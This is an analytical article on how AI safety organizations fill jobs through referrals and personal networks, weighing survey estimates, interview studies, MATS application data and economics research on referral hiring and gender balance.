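# Referral-based hiring and network insularity in AI safety organizations

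## How AI safety jobs are filled, and the advice to network

AI safety is research, policy work and organization-building meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Much of the field, and much of its funding, grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. In *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, Acelas (2025) divides the field's growth into stages. Before about 2016, a few writers and researchers worked out why the problem mattered, in works such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and on the discussion site LessWrong. From roughly 2016 to 2021, people who had taken up the problem built the skills and career standing to work on it.

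Some institutions of the EA movement come up in almost every account of hiring. The EA Forum is a public discussion site where job seekers and critics publish most of their complaints and some employers answer them. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a job board. EA Global is a series of conferences, with regional offshoots called EAGx, where job seekers meet potential employers. The field also circulates much of its research outside academic journals. Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, reported that researchers who expect human-level AI soon have little patience for writing formal papers, and that the community built its own parallel channels. People who read, publish and meet in the same few places come to know one another, and employers often hire from among them.

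### Routes into a job

In an open hiring round, the employer advertises the job publicly and anyone can apply. These rounds are usually long in AI safety. Gergő Gáspár (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, describes several interviews, paid work tests (timed tasks that resemble the job) and trials lasting a day or even a week. In a closed round, the employer considers only people it already knows, has approached or has heard of through contacts. Closed rounds take less time, which is part of their appeal to small organizations.

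Other people get jobs without going through a hiring round. They volunteer or do a small contract, and the organization offers them a paid post after seeing their work. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes one attempt. Marais, a freelance web designer, worked unpaid on the websites of two AI safety organizations while keeping up commercial projects, and after about six months had promising leads but no paid contract. A fellowship is a more formal version of this route. It places a trainee with a mentor for some months, and an organization that has seen the trainee's work may then offer a job.

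Discussions of "hiring through connections" tend to conflate referrals and references. In a referral, a contact brings a candidate to the employer's attention. A reference is an assessment by someone who has worked with the candidate, and employers usually ask for it late in selection. A candidate can easily have one without the other. For example, a staff member may refer someone they met at a conference without having seen their work, and an applicant unknown to the employer may do well in an open round and then supply excellent references.

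Most of what is known about references comes from MATS, a research training programme, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Teichman concluded that the strongest signal in hiring is having worked with a candidate directly, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. He calls such a colleague a "calibrated reference", meaning someone whose standards the employer knows well enough to interpret their praise. Ordinary academic letters counted for little because professors routinely describe their students as brilliant. Most of the interviews concerned technical research, and they covered what convinces an employer, not how candidates first came to the employer's notice.

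In small organizations, a single message can serve as both a referral and a reference. Ben West, who hires generalists (people who work in operations, organization-building, programme management and similar areas rather than research), discussed how to find highly skilled ones in a June 2026 reply to a comment on Marais's post. One option West listed was to ask for referrals from people West knows well enough to trust their judgment of who meets that standard. Such a referral also serves as a calibrated reference. West acknowledged that this approach produces no hires from outside West's own circle.

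### How much hiring runs through connections

There appears to be no field-wide count of how AI safety organizations found their staff. The available figures are guesses by two people who see a lot of the job market. Gáspár, who writes about building the field, would not be surprised if 30–50% of paid roles "in the movement" bypassed traditional open rounds. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours replied that he had the same overall impression, but that the share differed sharply by seniority. He guessed that employers make over 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior hires without a public posting.

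The two guesses are compatible. If 80% of senior hires and 20% of junior hires go unposted, the overall share is between 30% and 50% as long as senior people make up between a sixth and a half of all hires, which is plausible. But Gáspár and Barnes count slightly different things. Gáspár includes people who raise money for their own projects, who weren't hired in the usual sense. Barnes counts unadvertised roles, which could include promotions. Fellowships are also hard to classify, because a fellow who gets an offer from a mentor's organization may never have entered an open round for that job, even though the route began with a public call for applications. And "the movement" may include EA organizations that don't work on AI.

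A count of vacancies offers a rough check on Barnes's figure for senior staff. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) lists the 69 roles that eight AI safety organizations, excluding the large AI companies, had open on their public feeds on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and 6% were within reach of someone early in a career. If employers post a fifth of senior jobs and four fifths of the rest, as Barnes's guess implies, then every 100 posted jobs would correspond to 230 senior hires and about 68 others. Senior people would make up more than three quarters of all hiring, in a field whose own staff describe it as young, and about two thirds of all hiring would go unposted, well above Gáspár's upper figure. Senior vacancies may stay open longer and so be overrepresented in a one-day count, and eight organizations with machine-readable job feeds are hardly typical, but the mismatch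 is still a reason to treat Barnes's 80% as uncertain.

Gáspár also concludes that a person who applies only to open rounds cuts the chance of landing a role "by ~half". This does not follow, even if half of all roles do bypass open rounds, because the loss depends on how that person's chances in closed rounds compare with their chances in open ones. A newcomer might have a 10% chance of finding work in a year through open rounds and a 1% chance through all other routes combined. Ignoring the other routes would reduce the newcomer's overall chance by about a tenth. An insider with a 10% chance through open rounds and a 30% chance through contacts would lose about three quarters. The loss is half only for someone whose chances are the same through open rounds as through other routes.

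Gáspár could argue that networking gives newcomers an insider's odds, and perhaps it does. The value of networking would then depend on how much it raises a person's chances of being hired, which can't be determined from the share of jobs filled through closed rounds.

The evidence for generalists is somewhat better. It comes from two interview studies that two professionals ran in 2026 while trying to move into AI safety themselves. For the first study, they approached about 20 organizations, and 12 responded. They completed seven interviews, including a follow-up with someone they had already interviewed, and received one written answer. The findings therefore come from probably seven people, all senior staff who ran operations, finance, hiring or whole organizations. Most worked in governance or in field-building, which means recruiting and training people for the field. The interviewers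 sorted the material into themes, using an AI system for a first pass and checking every assignment by hand.

Four respondents said they most often hired generalists through a personal connection, and all but one of the others implied it. They might approach someone they already knew, follow a departing colleague's recommendation or hire an acquaintance from a conference. Some had tried open rounds, but these brought in few applications, or applicants who lacked context, meaning knowledge of the field's ideas, organizations, people and vocabulary. The leader of a small, established research organization, which had just filled its latest operations vacancy through a referral, disagreed that generalists were hard to find.

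The study is decent evidence that referrals are the normal channel for hiring generalists in governance and field-building organizations, but it cannot show what percentage of hires come through them. The agreement among its seven interviewees is striking, though the sample included few technical organizations. The interviewers had also begun with the idea of founding a fellowship for generalists, a bias they openly acknowledge. They write that the pattern emerged without prompting, yet one of their four sets of questions asked directly whether open rounds or referrals gave better results.

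The second study added 25 interviews: 18 with experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field, and seven with organization leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience, in areas such as law, government, technology and consulting. Most of them came to the interviewers through the first article, so people with frustrating experiences may well be over-represented, and the analysis does not separate those who had found work from those still looking. The second study also complicates the first study's picture of open hiring rounds, because one organization reported 670 applications for a single special-projects job. Hiring managers can fall back on people they already know when they have too many applicants as well as when they have too few.

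### Researchers have fellowships, and generalists mostly do not

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews all the posts and documents about hiring in the field that Żurek could find from roughly three years, and helps to explain why connections matter so much for generalists. Researchers have a standard way in through research fellowships, which Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete in 2026, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. Żurek suspects that less prestigious programmes do worse, but says that little information exists about most of them.

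Set beside Teichman's interviews, these numbers suggest that researchers need connections too. They just have a public way to get them. Anyone may apply to a fellowship, and those who succeed spend months with a mentor whose judgment employers already know how to read. At the end of it they have a calibrated reference, whether or not they knew anyone in the field beforehand. (Selection at these rates loses good people as well, as Żurek points out, since reviewers with thousands of applications can give each one very little time.)

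Generalists who apply to the same programmes will usually be rejected, because the programmes select for research skill. Few programmes exist for generalists, and one of the two interviewers found only about six when searching in late 2025. Żurek therefore concludes that a generalist's most promising route to a job is through personal connections. Żurek infers this from the lack of programmes, not from a count of hires. The conclusion is also not fully independent of the interview studies, since Żurek thanks both interviewers for feedback on the review. Żurek had only four months' experience of the field when writing it, and relied heavily on a handful of organizations that publish a lot. The reasoning is still sound, and it agrees with what the seven respondents said about their own hiring.

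The need for connections also varies among generalist roles. Żurek reports that organizations can typically hire from outside the AI safety community for finance or legal work. Programme management and talent management usually require knowledge of the field, so those hires often come from inside. Field-building is even harder to enter from outside, because field-builders are expected to have a broad network already and to know which organizations do what. For policy jobs, Żurek found some 15 to 20 relevant fellowships but almost no public information about what policy organizations look for when hiring.

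### The advice, and how it holds up

Job seekers in this position are consistently told to go to events, get to know people, and publish work. Gáspár considers the EA Global and EAGx conferences the best place to network, and estimates that around half of the people and content there are about AI safety. A newcomer with enough background to be admitted could also fly in a week early and work from a shared office used by the local community. Gáspár also recommends volunteering on small projects, asking well-connected people for feedback on one's plans, and learning a long list of the field's concepts, books and leading figures. Candidates are also advised to show their value alignment, meaning their commitment to the organization's mission, without faking their views.

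Gáspár believes people can build context pretty fast. Tom Rowlands, who worked at the large EA funder Open Philanthropy and was speaking personally, replied that it can take much longer for some senior jobs. For example, a financier who wants to become a grantmaker may need to know the strengths and weaknesses of competing strategies and the wider funding landscape.

Employers give similar advice. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarizes, for job hunters, a survey by Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 38 people who run AI safety organizations. The respondents strongly emphasized doing work in public, such as showing projects, writing posts and comments, making videos, and building useful tools. Employers need to know that a candidate can do the work and is energetic and reasonable, and public work is one way to find out. Respondents also recommended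 attending events and getting to know people, especially for jobs in Washington.

The leaders also recommended training. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) lists the programmes respondents mentioned most, starting with the introductory courses of BlueDot, a training organization, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Several respondents thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, all the context needed for a job outside technical research.

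The survey records what leaders recommend, but Barnes does not give the number of respondents behind each piece of advice or say how these 38 organizations found their own most recent hires. One finding from the second interview study supports the advice more directly. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions about values that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Where employers ask such questions, attending a conference can help a candidate in an open round, even without a referral.

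An anonymous job seeker's account on the EA Forum is a useful test of the advice to network, because the job seeker followed it. They joined talent directories and arranged one-to-one conversations with staff at organizations they hoped to join. Some of those organizations later contacted them about a role, and others wrote because a contact had passed on their name. The meetings went well, but each ended with the organization strongly encouraging the job seeker to apply for a position that was now publicly advertised. They submitted 15 applications, had seven interviews and spent 14 hours on work tests, but received no offers and no feedback.

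One person's poor results cannot settle whether networking works. A commenter who had advised on the order of hundreds of people seeking similar jobs vouched for the job seeker as highly capable, so weak skills are not the obvious explanation, but nobody can say how the same person would have done without the contacts. The networking did produce referrals, in the sense that employers knew the person's name and made contact first. But apparently nobody could describe the job seeker's work to those employers. The organizations also put a promising acquaintance through the same process as everyone else, as critics of closed hiring ask. The more employers do this, the less a friendly conversation at a conference helps a candidate.

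Contacts can help in less direct ways. In a comment on Gáspár's post, a senior professional named Denis recalled an interviewer who turned him down after an hour, explained exactly which skills he was missing, set up another call, and introduced him to several people. Denis called this the norm within EA. Gáspár thought it happened in a minority of cases, and that most people who fail early get an email saying individual feedback isn't possible.

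Marais, who had repeatedly heard the advice to publish, agreed that it was not bad for many people but questioned whether writing in public was a good use of time for, say, an operations specialist. West, replying from the employer's side, shared the doubt and thought it better to advise people to demonstrate success in the work they want to be hired for, which usually involves no writing. West made a partial exception for recruiting, where writing an article about the work may be one of the better ways to show skill.

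West and the 38 leaders disagree less than it first appears, since the leaders also wanted to see projects and tools. West concedes that success in generalist roles can be particularly hard to demonstrate. A web designer can show a website, but someone who has kept an organization's accounts in order or calmed a quarrelling team has little to put online. Only former colleagues can vouch for that kind of work, and AI safety employers usually don't know a newcomer's former colleagues.

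Networking can also do only so much for job seekers as a group. In *Thank You For Your Time*, Julia Michaels (2024) studied people looking for work across EA, some of whom named a lack of the "right" connections as a barrier. Michaels suggested more networking among several possible remedies, but warned that none of them would solve the core problem, which is that more people want these jobs than there are openings.

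## Why organizations prefer candidates they know

Even with far more applicants than openings, many AI safety organizations hesitate to advertise every job and take the best person who replies, because they are short of people to supervise new hires. In Teichman's interviews, MATS Research found that even where there was money to hire more researchers, there were too few senior people to guide them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, and growing too quickly can overwhelm existing staff.

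An organization that can't spare time for training looks for people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute right away. Dealing with a bad hire would also take up senior staff's scarce time, so the organization wants strong evidence before hiring someone. This is why the interviewees valued having worked with a candidate, or a calibrated reference, above credentials, interviews and even publications.

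It makes sense that they would want this kind of evidence, because a work test lasting a few hours can hardly show whether someone works well independently. Some organizations told MATS that even three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who work well only under close supervision.

MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions. It also has some interest in the conclusion, because it runs a fellowship that supplies employers with this kind of reference. The account doesn't fit some larger organizations, which had enough supervisors but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

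Organizations that need independent people don't necessarily need people they already know. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the training organization BlueDot spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They also wanted people who could lead work on their own and who cared about AI risk, but they were willing to accept a strong record from outside the field. However, three organizations in the second interview study of generalists had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the community. Employers can avoid this problem by choosing someone they know, though a candidate with an unfamiliar record may be just as good.

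### What a bad hire costs

Gáspár adds that organizations are very reluctant to fire people, partly because funders pay attention to how they are managed and may see a dismissal as a warning sign. Ball, a job seeker, had applied for about 25 EA-aligned roles before writing *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025). One commenter on the post guessed that even a slightly poor hire could take up more than 60 hours of staff time a year. The commenter also cited a survey in which leaders at an EA coordination meeting estimated how much more their first-choice candidate was worth than their second. The median estimate was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff.

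These figures are weak evidence. Ball pointed out that only seven people had answered, and another commenter, Jason, doubted that hiring processes are reliable enough to identify the best candidate. If an employer reran a hiring round with different test questions, a different person might well come first.

If the figures are right, they also count against closed rounds. When the best candidate is worth $225,000 more than the runner-up, an employer who considers only acquaintances risks missing someone very valuable. The argument for hiring acquaintances is stronger if most good candidates are about equally good and the main danger is hiring a bad one. Ball made roughly this argument from the applicant's side, saying that many people could do a typical communications or fundraising job well enough and that employers should try their professional networks before paying for a full open round.

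### The work of assessing strangers

Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to deal with someone he already knew than to have to vet "a random person from the internet."

This work takes many hours when there are many applicants. One interviewee said reviewers spend 30 seconds on each CV. At that rate, the organization that received 670 applications for one special-projects job would have needed almost six hours for a first reading. At five minutes each, it would have needed about 56 hours. Applicant numbers vary a lot. Most of the jobs Ball applied for attracted 300 to 400 people and one attracted over 1,200, while a staff member at 80,000 Hours reported between 91 and 137 applicants in each of five rounds. These figures cover EA jobs generally, and many applications are hardly serious.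 One commenter, who prefers recommendations to open rounds, was sure that more than 800 of the 1,200 had no chance.

AI has made written applications less useful as a filter. Applying now takes so little effort that an application no longer shows interest, nor does a well-written answer show that the applicant can think clearly. Hiring teams in the second interview study described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be authentic. One recruiter spoke to applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

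Employers can rely more on people they trust, but they can also ask applicants to do some work. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. In the first interview study, respondents treated a practical work test as the main signal for operations jobs, whatever they thought about other criteria. So the weight that MATS's interviewees put on references may be specific to research, where independence and judgement are harder to test. Employers of operations staff may use contacts mostly to find candidates and work tests to choose between them.

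### How much an endorsement tells an employer

An example with invented numbers shows why an endorsement is so attractive. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them (5%) are suitable, and insiders know all the applicants. If the insiders endorse 60% of the suitable applicants and 5% of the unsuitable ones, they endorse 30 suitable people and about 48 unsuitable ones. An endorsed applicant then has about a 39% chance of being suitable, compared with 5% for applicants overall.

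Now suppose the employer uses a work test instead, which 70% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable applicants pass. Then 35 suitable and 190 unsuitable people pass, so someone who passes has about a 16% chance of being suitable. A second test with the same pass rates raises this to about 39% if the results are independent. Two tests written by the same employer probably miss some of the same weaknesses, so the real figure would be lower. The employer learns about as much from two tests as from one endorsement, but has to mark 1,225 tests in total.

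The endorsement is this informative only because the insiders rarely endorse unsuitable people. If they endorsed 30% of unsuitable applicants, as someone might after a pleasant conversation at a conference, an endorsed applicant would have less than a 10% chance of being suitable. Employers therefore care a lot about whether a reference is calibrated.

The example also assumed that insiders know everyone. Suppose instead that they know only one applicant in ten, and that suitable people are no more likely than others to be known. The insiders then know five of the 50 suitable applicants and endorse three of them. The other 47 go unendorsed, but so do most of the unsuitable applicants, so an applicant without an endorsement still has a 4.7% chance of being suitable, barely below the original 5%. For an applicant whom insiders know but choose not to endorse, the chance is about 2%. An employer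 who treats strangers as if insiders had chosen not to endorse them will underrate them. But an employer with a single vacancy may be satisfied with about eight endorsed candidates, three of them suitable, and never find out about the other 47 suitable applicants.

### What research finds about referred workers

Employers in many industries rely on referrals. *Referral Hire Presence*, by Pieper and colleagues, cites estimates that referrals fill 30% to 50% of an organization's openings. Gáspár guessed the same range for the share of jobs in the movement that bypass open rounds. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that AI safety may not be unusual in how much it hires through connections.

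*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) uses personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high-tech. Referred applicants had similar skills on paper to other applicants but were more likely to be offered the job and to accept it. Referred workers were about as productive as their colleagues on most measures, although referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred high-tech workers produced more patents. Referred workers were also less likely to leave. Pieper and colleagues put the extra profit from referred workers in this study at 21% to 39%.

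Other studies disagree about whether referred workers perform better. Referred workers did better than others in one call centre. Pieper and colleagues cite a 1990 study of bank tellers as showing that referred workers perform better, while Pallais and Sands cite the same study as showing that they perform worse.

One reason for the disagreement is that these studies observe only the people employers hired. If an employer gives applicants extra credit for a referral, it will hire some who look weaker on paper and hire strangers only if they look very strong. The two groups may then perform equally well even though the referrals contained useful information.

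Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, avoided this problem by hiring workers themselves. In 2013 they hired workers in the Philippines through oDesk, an online marketplace for contract work, and asked them to recommend others. Pallais and Sands then hired every applicant who asked for $3 an hour or less, whether or not anyone had recommended them. Four months later they set up a second firm under a different name, offered all 435 of these workers a new job and hired the 265 who accepted. None of the people who had made the referrals worked there. Referred workers submitted their work on 76% of days, compared with about 66% for the others, and 82% of them applied to continue, compared with 62% of the others. The gaps remained about as large after Pallais and Sands controlled for everything on the workers' résumés.

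The first job involved six days of work. Pallais and Sands found that, among workers with the same record over the first five days, those who had been referred were more likely to submit their work on the last day. This supports employers who say they learn things from a recommendation that they would not learn from a trial.

However, the quality of a referral depended heavily on who made it. People referred by the worst-performing fifth of referrers did worse than strangers, while people whose referrers knew them well tended to do better than expected from their résumés. A recommendation from a strong colleague who has worked with the candidate therefore deserves much more weight than one from someone who met the candidate at a conference.

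In a separate experiment, pairs of workers had to agree on a slogan for a public service announcement. Referred workers were more than twice as likely to submit the same slogan as their partner when that partner had referred them. A stranger can't match this advantage by doing well on a test, and it matters for small organizations, where a new employee may well work alongside whoever referred them.

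Pallais and Sands also simulated an employer who hires the half of applicants predicted to perform best. An employer who sees only résumés hires 58% of referred applicants and 39% of the others. Also seeing who has a referral raises the first figure to 79% and lowers the second to 9%, but the share of days on which the hired workers submit their work rises only from 78.5% to 79.1%. An employer who ignores résumés and looks only at referrals does nearly as well, at 77.5%, compared with 71% for hiring at random. In this setting, a referral was a good substitute for reading applications but added very little for an employer who had already read them.

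It is hard to know how far these results apply to AI safety. The oDesk tasks were simple, such as answering questions about a table of flights, and mostly tested diligence. The workers' previous jobs had also been short. AI safety organizations want judgement and independence over several years, and referrals might be more or less informative about those qualities. Pallais and Sands argue that referrals should be at least as informative in ordinary jobs, because the oDesk referrers had little to lose from recommending a poor worker. That reasoning applies well to AI safety, where people who recommend a candidate expect to deal with the same few employers again. The high-tech firms that Burks and colleagues studied do more similar work, but they are large and can absorb a hiring mistake more easily than a small non-profit can.

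### Context and commitment

Employers also prefer familiar candidates because they want people who have context and share their values. Gáspár thinks a lack of context is the least obvious reason experienced professionals get rejected early. One such professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round, and didn't understand why until they attended an EA conference.

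Gáspár defends hiring for value alignment mainly as a way to avoid endless arguments. A hiring manager may wonder whether a candidate takes catastrophic risks seriously, and how much time they would spend disagreeing about strategy. For senior jobs, Gáspár expects managers to choose a less experienced insider over a seasoned professional who might dispute which AI risks matter most. Hiring for value alignment, like preferring people who need little supervision, saves senior staff time.

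But Gáspár also lists operations and communications among the jobs for which context matters less. The organizations in the first interview study usually filled operations jobs through personal connections, so a need for context can't be the whole explanation.

David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, disagreed with Gáspár about what candidates need to know. Kristoffersson required candidates to take AI risk seriously, focus on impact and accept that advanced AI might arrive fairly soon, but did not care whether they knew the field's vocabulary, people or events. When Gáspár asked whether they should at least know some standard terms, Kristoffersson replied that they should understand that AI might develop very fast, but need not know the phrase "takeoff speed". Kristoffersson warned that this might be a minority view among employers, and had deliberately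 tried to hire more widely because EA and AI safety groups did too much in-group hiring. Even so, requiring candidates to agree about timelines excludes some people who understand the arguments well.

An anonymous commenter on Marais's post, DW11, pointed out that a person can have context without commitment. The commenter had plenty of context in a current job outside AI but didn't think much of the product, and would probably leave for something better. DW11 suggested that a long history in EA or AI safety predicts that a person won't leave in this way.

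This is a reasonable argument for hiring people with a history in the community, but newcomers have no such history. The first interview study found that hiring managers might mistake low context for low alignment. A committed newcomer may not yet know the language insiders use to express commitment, while someone who knows it may only be pretending. The mistake is serious because context is much easier to acquire than professional judgement, which takes years to develop. Several respondents thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. One organization had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience and reported excellent results.

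The respondents disagreed about how to weigh the two. Some put alignment first because they found a lack of commitment harder to fix than a lack of knowledge. Others thought that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries had already shown commitment, and that further screening only drove away strong candidates. They also disagreed about research managers. One respondent thought that even people who were good at managing projects would struggle in the role without research context. Nobody appears to have tested systematically which kind of hire does better.

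### Hiring within one's own circle

Ben West's comments on Marais's post show how an employer who knows the drawbacks of referrals can still find them useful. West wanted a job advertisement to say that the role needed a highly skilled generalist, but he found a problem with every wording. "Senior" discourages talented young people because it suggests years of experience. Asking for people who can do a certain task mostly tests their self-confidence, and asking for people who have already done it excludes anyone from a different background. West was left with referrals from trusted contacts, even though they reach only a narrow group of people.

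Mark Aiken, another commenter, replied that if every employer hired from an existing circle, the community would not grow. It would be "just musical chairs", with the same people moving between the same organizations. Aiken argued that the field needs more people to respond to urgent problems and use the additional funding it expects. Aiken also thought that employers could write better advertisements. An advertisement for an "HR manager" might attract anyone who has run recruitment, but if one for an "HR specialist" mentioned setting pay and following employment law in several countries, Aiken would not apply because he or she lacks some of that expertise.

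Better advertisements would reduce the number of unsuitable applications, but West still would not know which of the remaining applicants were highly skilled. Aiken's warning also matters more for generalists than for researchers, because research fellowships keep introducing employers to people they don't know. An employer who finds generalists only through contacts will keep choosing from much the same group.

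## What the practice does to outsiders and to the makeup of the field

When employers keep hiring from the same group, they may miss talented outsiders, and the insiders may come to think alike. In 2022 an EA Forum user whose experience was mostly in existential risk work made this criticism of the EA movement as a whole. The author argued that relying heavily on personal connections discourages criticism, because people find it harder to notice the mistakes of people they like, and harder still to point them out. The author also argued that it makes the movement less diverse, harder to expand and easier for an untrustworthy person to exploit. The author had joined an EA-aligned employer as someone who shared its values but was outside the community, and thought hiring managers were wrong to assume that only community members could believe in their mission.

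Most of the author's evidence was about grants. Several large donors did not accept general applications, and grantmakers often shared friends, employers or houses with the people they funded. The author soon corrected two of the examples. The author also considered this evidence the weakest part of the post, because there was no obvious way to compare EA with other communities. The author was most confident that some level of reliance on connections is harmful, but did not know whether EA had reached it.

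Anyone arguing against AI safety hiring in particular also has to show that connections determine whom employers consider, that access to connections depends on things unrelated to ability, and that people recommend others like themselves. They must then show that a staff chosen this way overlooks talented people and its own mistakes.

### Whom employers consider

Connections obviously matter in a closed round, but it is less clear how much they matter when anyone can apply. Records from MATS, the research training programme, help answer this. MATS (2026) analysed five cohorts of its applicants, and MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, each of whom could name up to two referees. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of the others. The others include 412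 people with no referee on record, many of whom had probably been rejected at an earlier stage. Excluding them raises the second figure to 8.9%.

Applicants with a referee inside the field were about twice as likely to succeed, but about three quarters of the applicants whom mentors ranked (140 of 189) had no such referee.

The gap may reflect ability. If mentors gave applicants with connections too much credit, those who got in should do worse than the other fellows, who would have had to clear a higher bar. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* gives figures for the previous cohort, in which they did slightly better. The average mentor rating was 7.65 out of 10 for the 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.31 for the other 54. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because the sample is small and mentors rated fellows partly on their knowledge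 of AI safety and commitment to the mission, where people with a history in the field would naturally do well.

Familiarity with the community seems to matter less at MATS than at some employers, who ask applicants screening questions about events. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, predicted success barely better than chance. But MATS runs a public competition for mostly research places, so its records can't show how much familiarity matters when a small organization looks for an operations manager by asking around.

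### Who gets to know the right people

Getting to know people in AI safety takes time and often money. Some EA job seekers have said they could not attend the movement's conferences because they lacked the funds or the right citizenship to travel. Many newcomers also work for free. Marais did so for six months, and had heard "whispers of exploitation" from others trying to enter the field.

Karen Maria Alston, a commenter on Marais's post, asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of Alston's mentors was leaving because of family obligations and the need for an income. Marais wondered whether this selection might be partly appropriate, since the field depends on a small number of donors and its jobs may be insecure. An employer might reasonably want someone who copes well with insecurity, but having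 savings or a partner with a salary doesn't show that a person does.

The second interview study found that experienced professionals also struggled to work out what employers wanted. Nine candidates did not know which signals mattered. One, with a decade of experience in product development, heard that it would help to show agency by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Someone who matched candidates to jobs had to screen for qualities such as taste and "unique online presence", which had no agreed definitions. Along with employers' difficulty in interpreting outside credentials, these accounts suggest that some capable people fail to get hired because they and the employers don't understand each other.

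An applicant in Rome suspected that distance played a part too. Since 2019, this person had applied for about 70 EA-aligned jobs and received three first-round interviews. The applicant had worked mostly as a founder and content creator, had few institutional references, and lived far from the movement's main hubs. The applicant argued that when two candidates look similar on paper, employers find it easier to trust the one whose background they understand or whom they have seen around.

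Competition alone could explain why the applicant got only three interviews from 70 applications. If an employer interviews 15 out of 300 applicants, an average applicant has a 5% chance of an interview and would expect three or four from 70 such applications. The applicant also acknowledged that weak experience or writing might be the reason.

*The Cost of a Closed Loop* (2026) was written under a pseudonym by a designer of AI products who wanted to use AI to help animals. An AI safety organization rejected the designer from its programmes three times in nine months. Meanwhile, it described one of the designer's products in its fundraising material, and it later asked the designer to volunteer as a graphic designer. Another programme reversed a rejection without explanation after the designer asked for feedback.

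This organization already knew the designer's work, so lack of visibility can't explain the rejections. The essay implies that the designer lacked an advocate inside the organization, but the designer may instead have been a poor fit for programmes with other aims. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right from one side's account.

All of these accounts come from people who chose to write or give an interview, and people who found jobs easily have less reason to do either. Cathy Bogaart, who has worked in communications for more than 20 years, commented on Marais's post that she had followed a similar route and worked for AI safety organizations without meeting the obstacles others described.

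A 2023 survey asked 91 EA job seekers what was holding them back. Nineteen mentioned needing to change fields, 13 mentioned competition, and only seven mentioned lacking a professional network. But when offered a list of kinds of help, 60 chose networking strategies, more than chose anything else. Most job seekers apparently think connections would help them, though few see a lack of connections as their main problem.

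### Whether people recommend people like themselves

*The Cost of a Closed Loop* also covers how referrals would affect a movement that is already 70% male if three out of four people refer someone of their own gender. Out of 100 people, the 70 men would refer 52.5 men on average and the 30 women would refer 7.5, so the referred pool would be 60% male. If the people in that pool made referrals at the same rates, the next pool would be 55% male, and later ones would approach 50%. The designer instead guesses that the result is a closed loop of mostly men.

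If men and women both refer their own gender three quarters of the time, women's share of referrals rises above their 30% share of the movement. Women are then referring women far more often than that 30% would predict, which more than offsets men's referrals of other men. If men refer men 85% of the time while women refer men and women equally, the referred pool is 74.5% male, and that share approaches 77% over repeated rounds.

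If a share *m* of the group is male, men refer men at a rate *a*, and women refer men at a rate *b*, the referred pool has a male share of *am* + *b*(1 − *m*). Over repeated rounds, this share approaches *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*). That limit depends only on the two rates, which nobody appears to have measured in AI safety.

Economists have measured the effects of referral hiring in other fields. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2018) describes an experiment in recruiting survey interviewers in Malawi. The employer advertised with flyers, tested everyone who came, and then offered each applicant a fee for referring a friend or relative. It randomly assigned applicants to refer a man, a woman, or anyone they liked. Women made up 38% of the people who answered the flyers but only 30% of those referred by applicants who could choose anyone. Among these applicants,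 men referred men 77% of the time, and women referred women 43% of the time.

Beaman and colleagues found that men knew suitable women to refer. Men who had to refer a woman were as likely to produce a candidate as men who had to refer a man, and the women referred were as likely to qualify as the men referred. Paying men more if their candidate did well made no real difference to how often they chose women.

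| Who refers whom | Referred pool from a group that is 70% male | Share after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women each refer their own gender 75% of the time | 60% male | 50% male |
| Men refer men 85% of the time; women refer women 50% of the time | 74.5% male | 77% male |
| Rates in Malawi, from Beaman and colleagues | 71% male | 71% male |

Whether a referred pool that is 71% male makes AI safety more male depends on who would apply otherwise. Among MATS applicants who gave their gender, the share of men fell from 73% to 67% over four cohorts, according to counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* Compared with the latest cohort's applicants, referrals at the Malawian rates would result in about one more man in every 30 hires. MATS's selection made little difference to the gender balance, since 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women met the mentors' standard across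 the four cohorts.

The wider AI labour market is also mostly male. Women make up 22% of people working in AI and machine learning, according to *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025). WomenTech Network quotes LinkedIn figures showing that women made up 34.3% of AI professionals in the United States in 2025 but only 26% of new hires into AI roles. In a 2024 survey of the EA community, 26.3% of respondents were women and 68.8% were men. An AI safety organization's staff could therefore be more than two thirds male even if it never used referrals.

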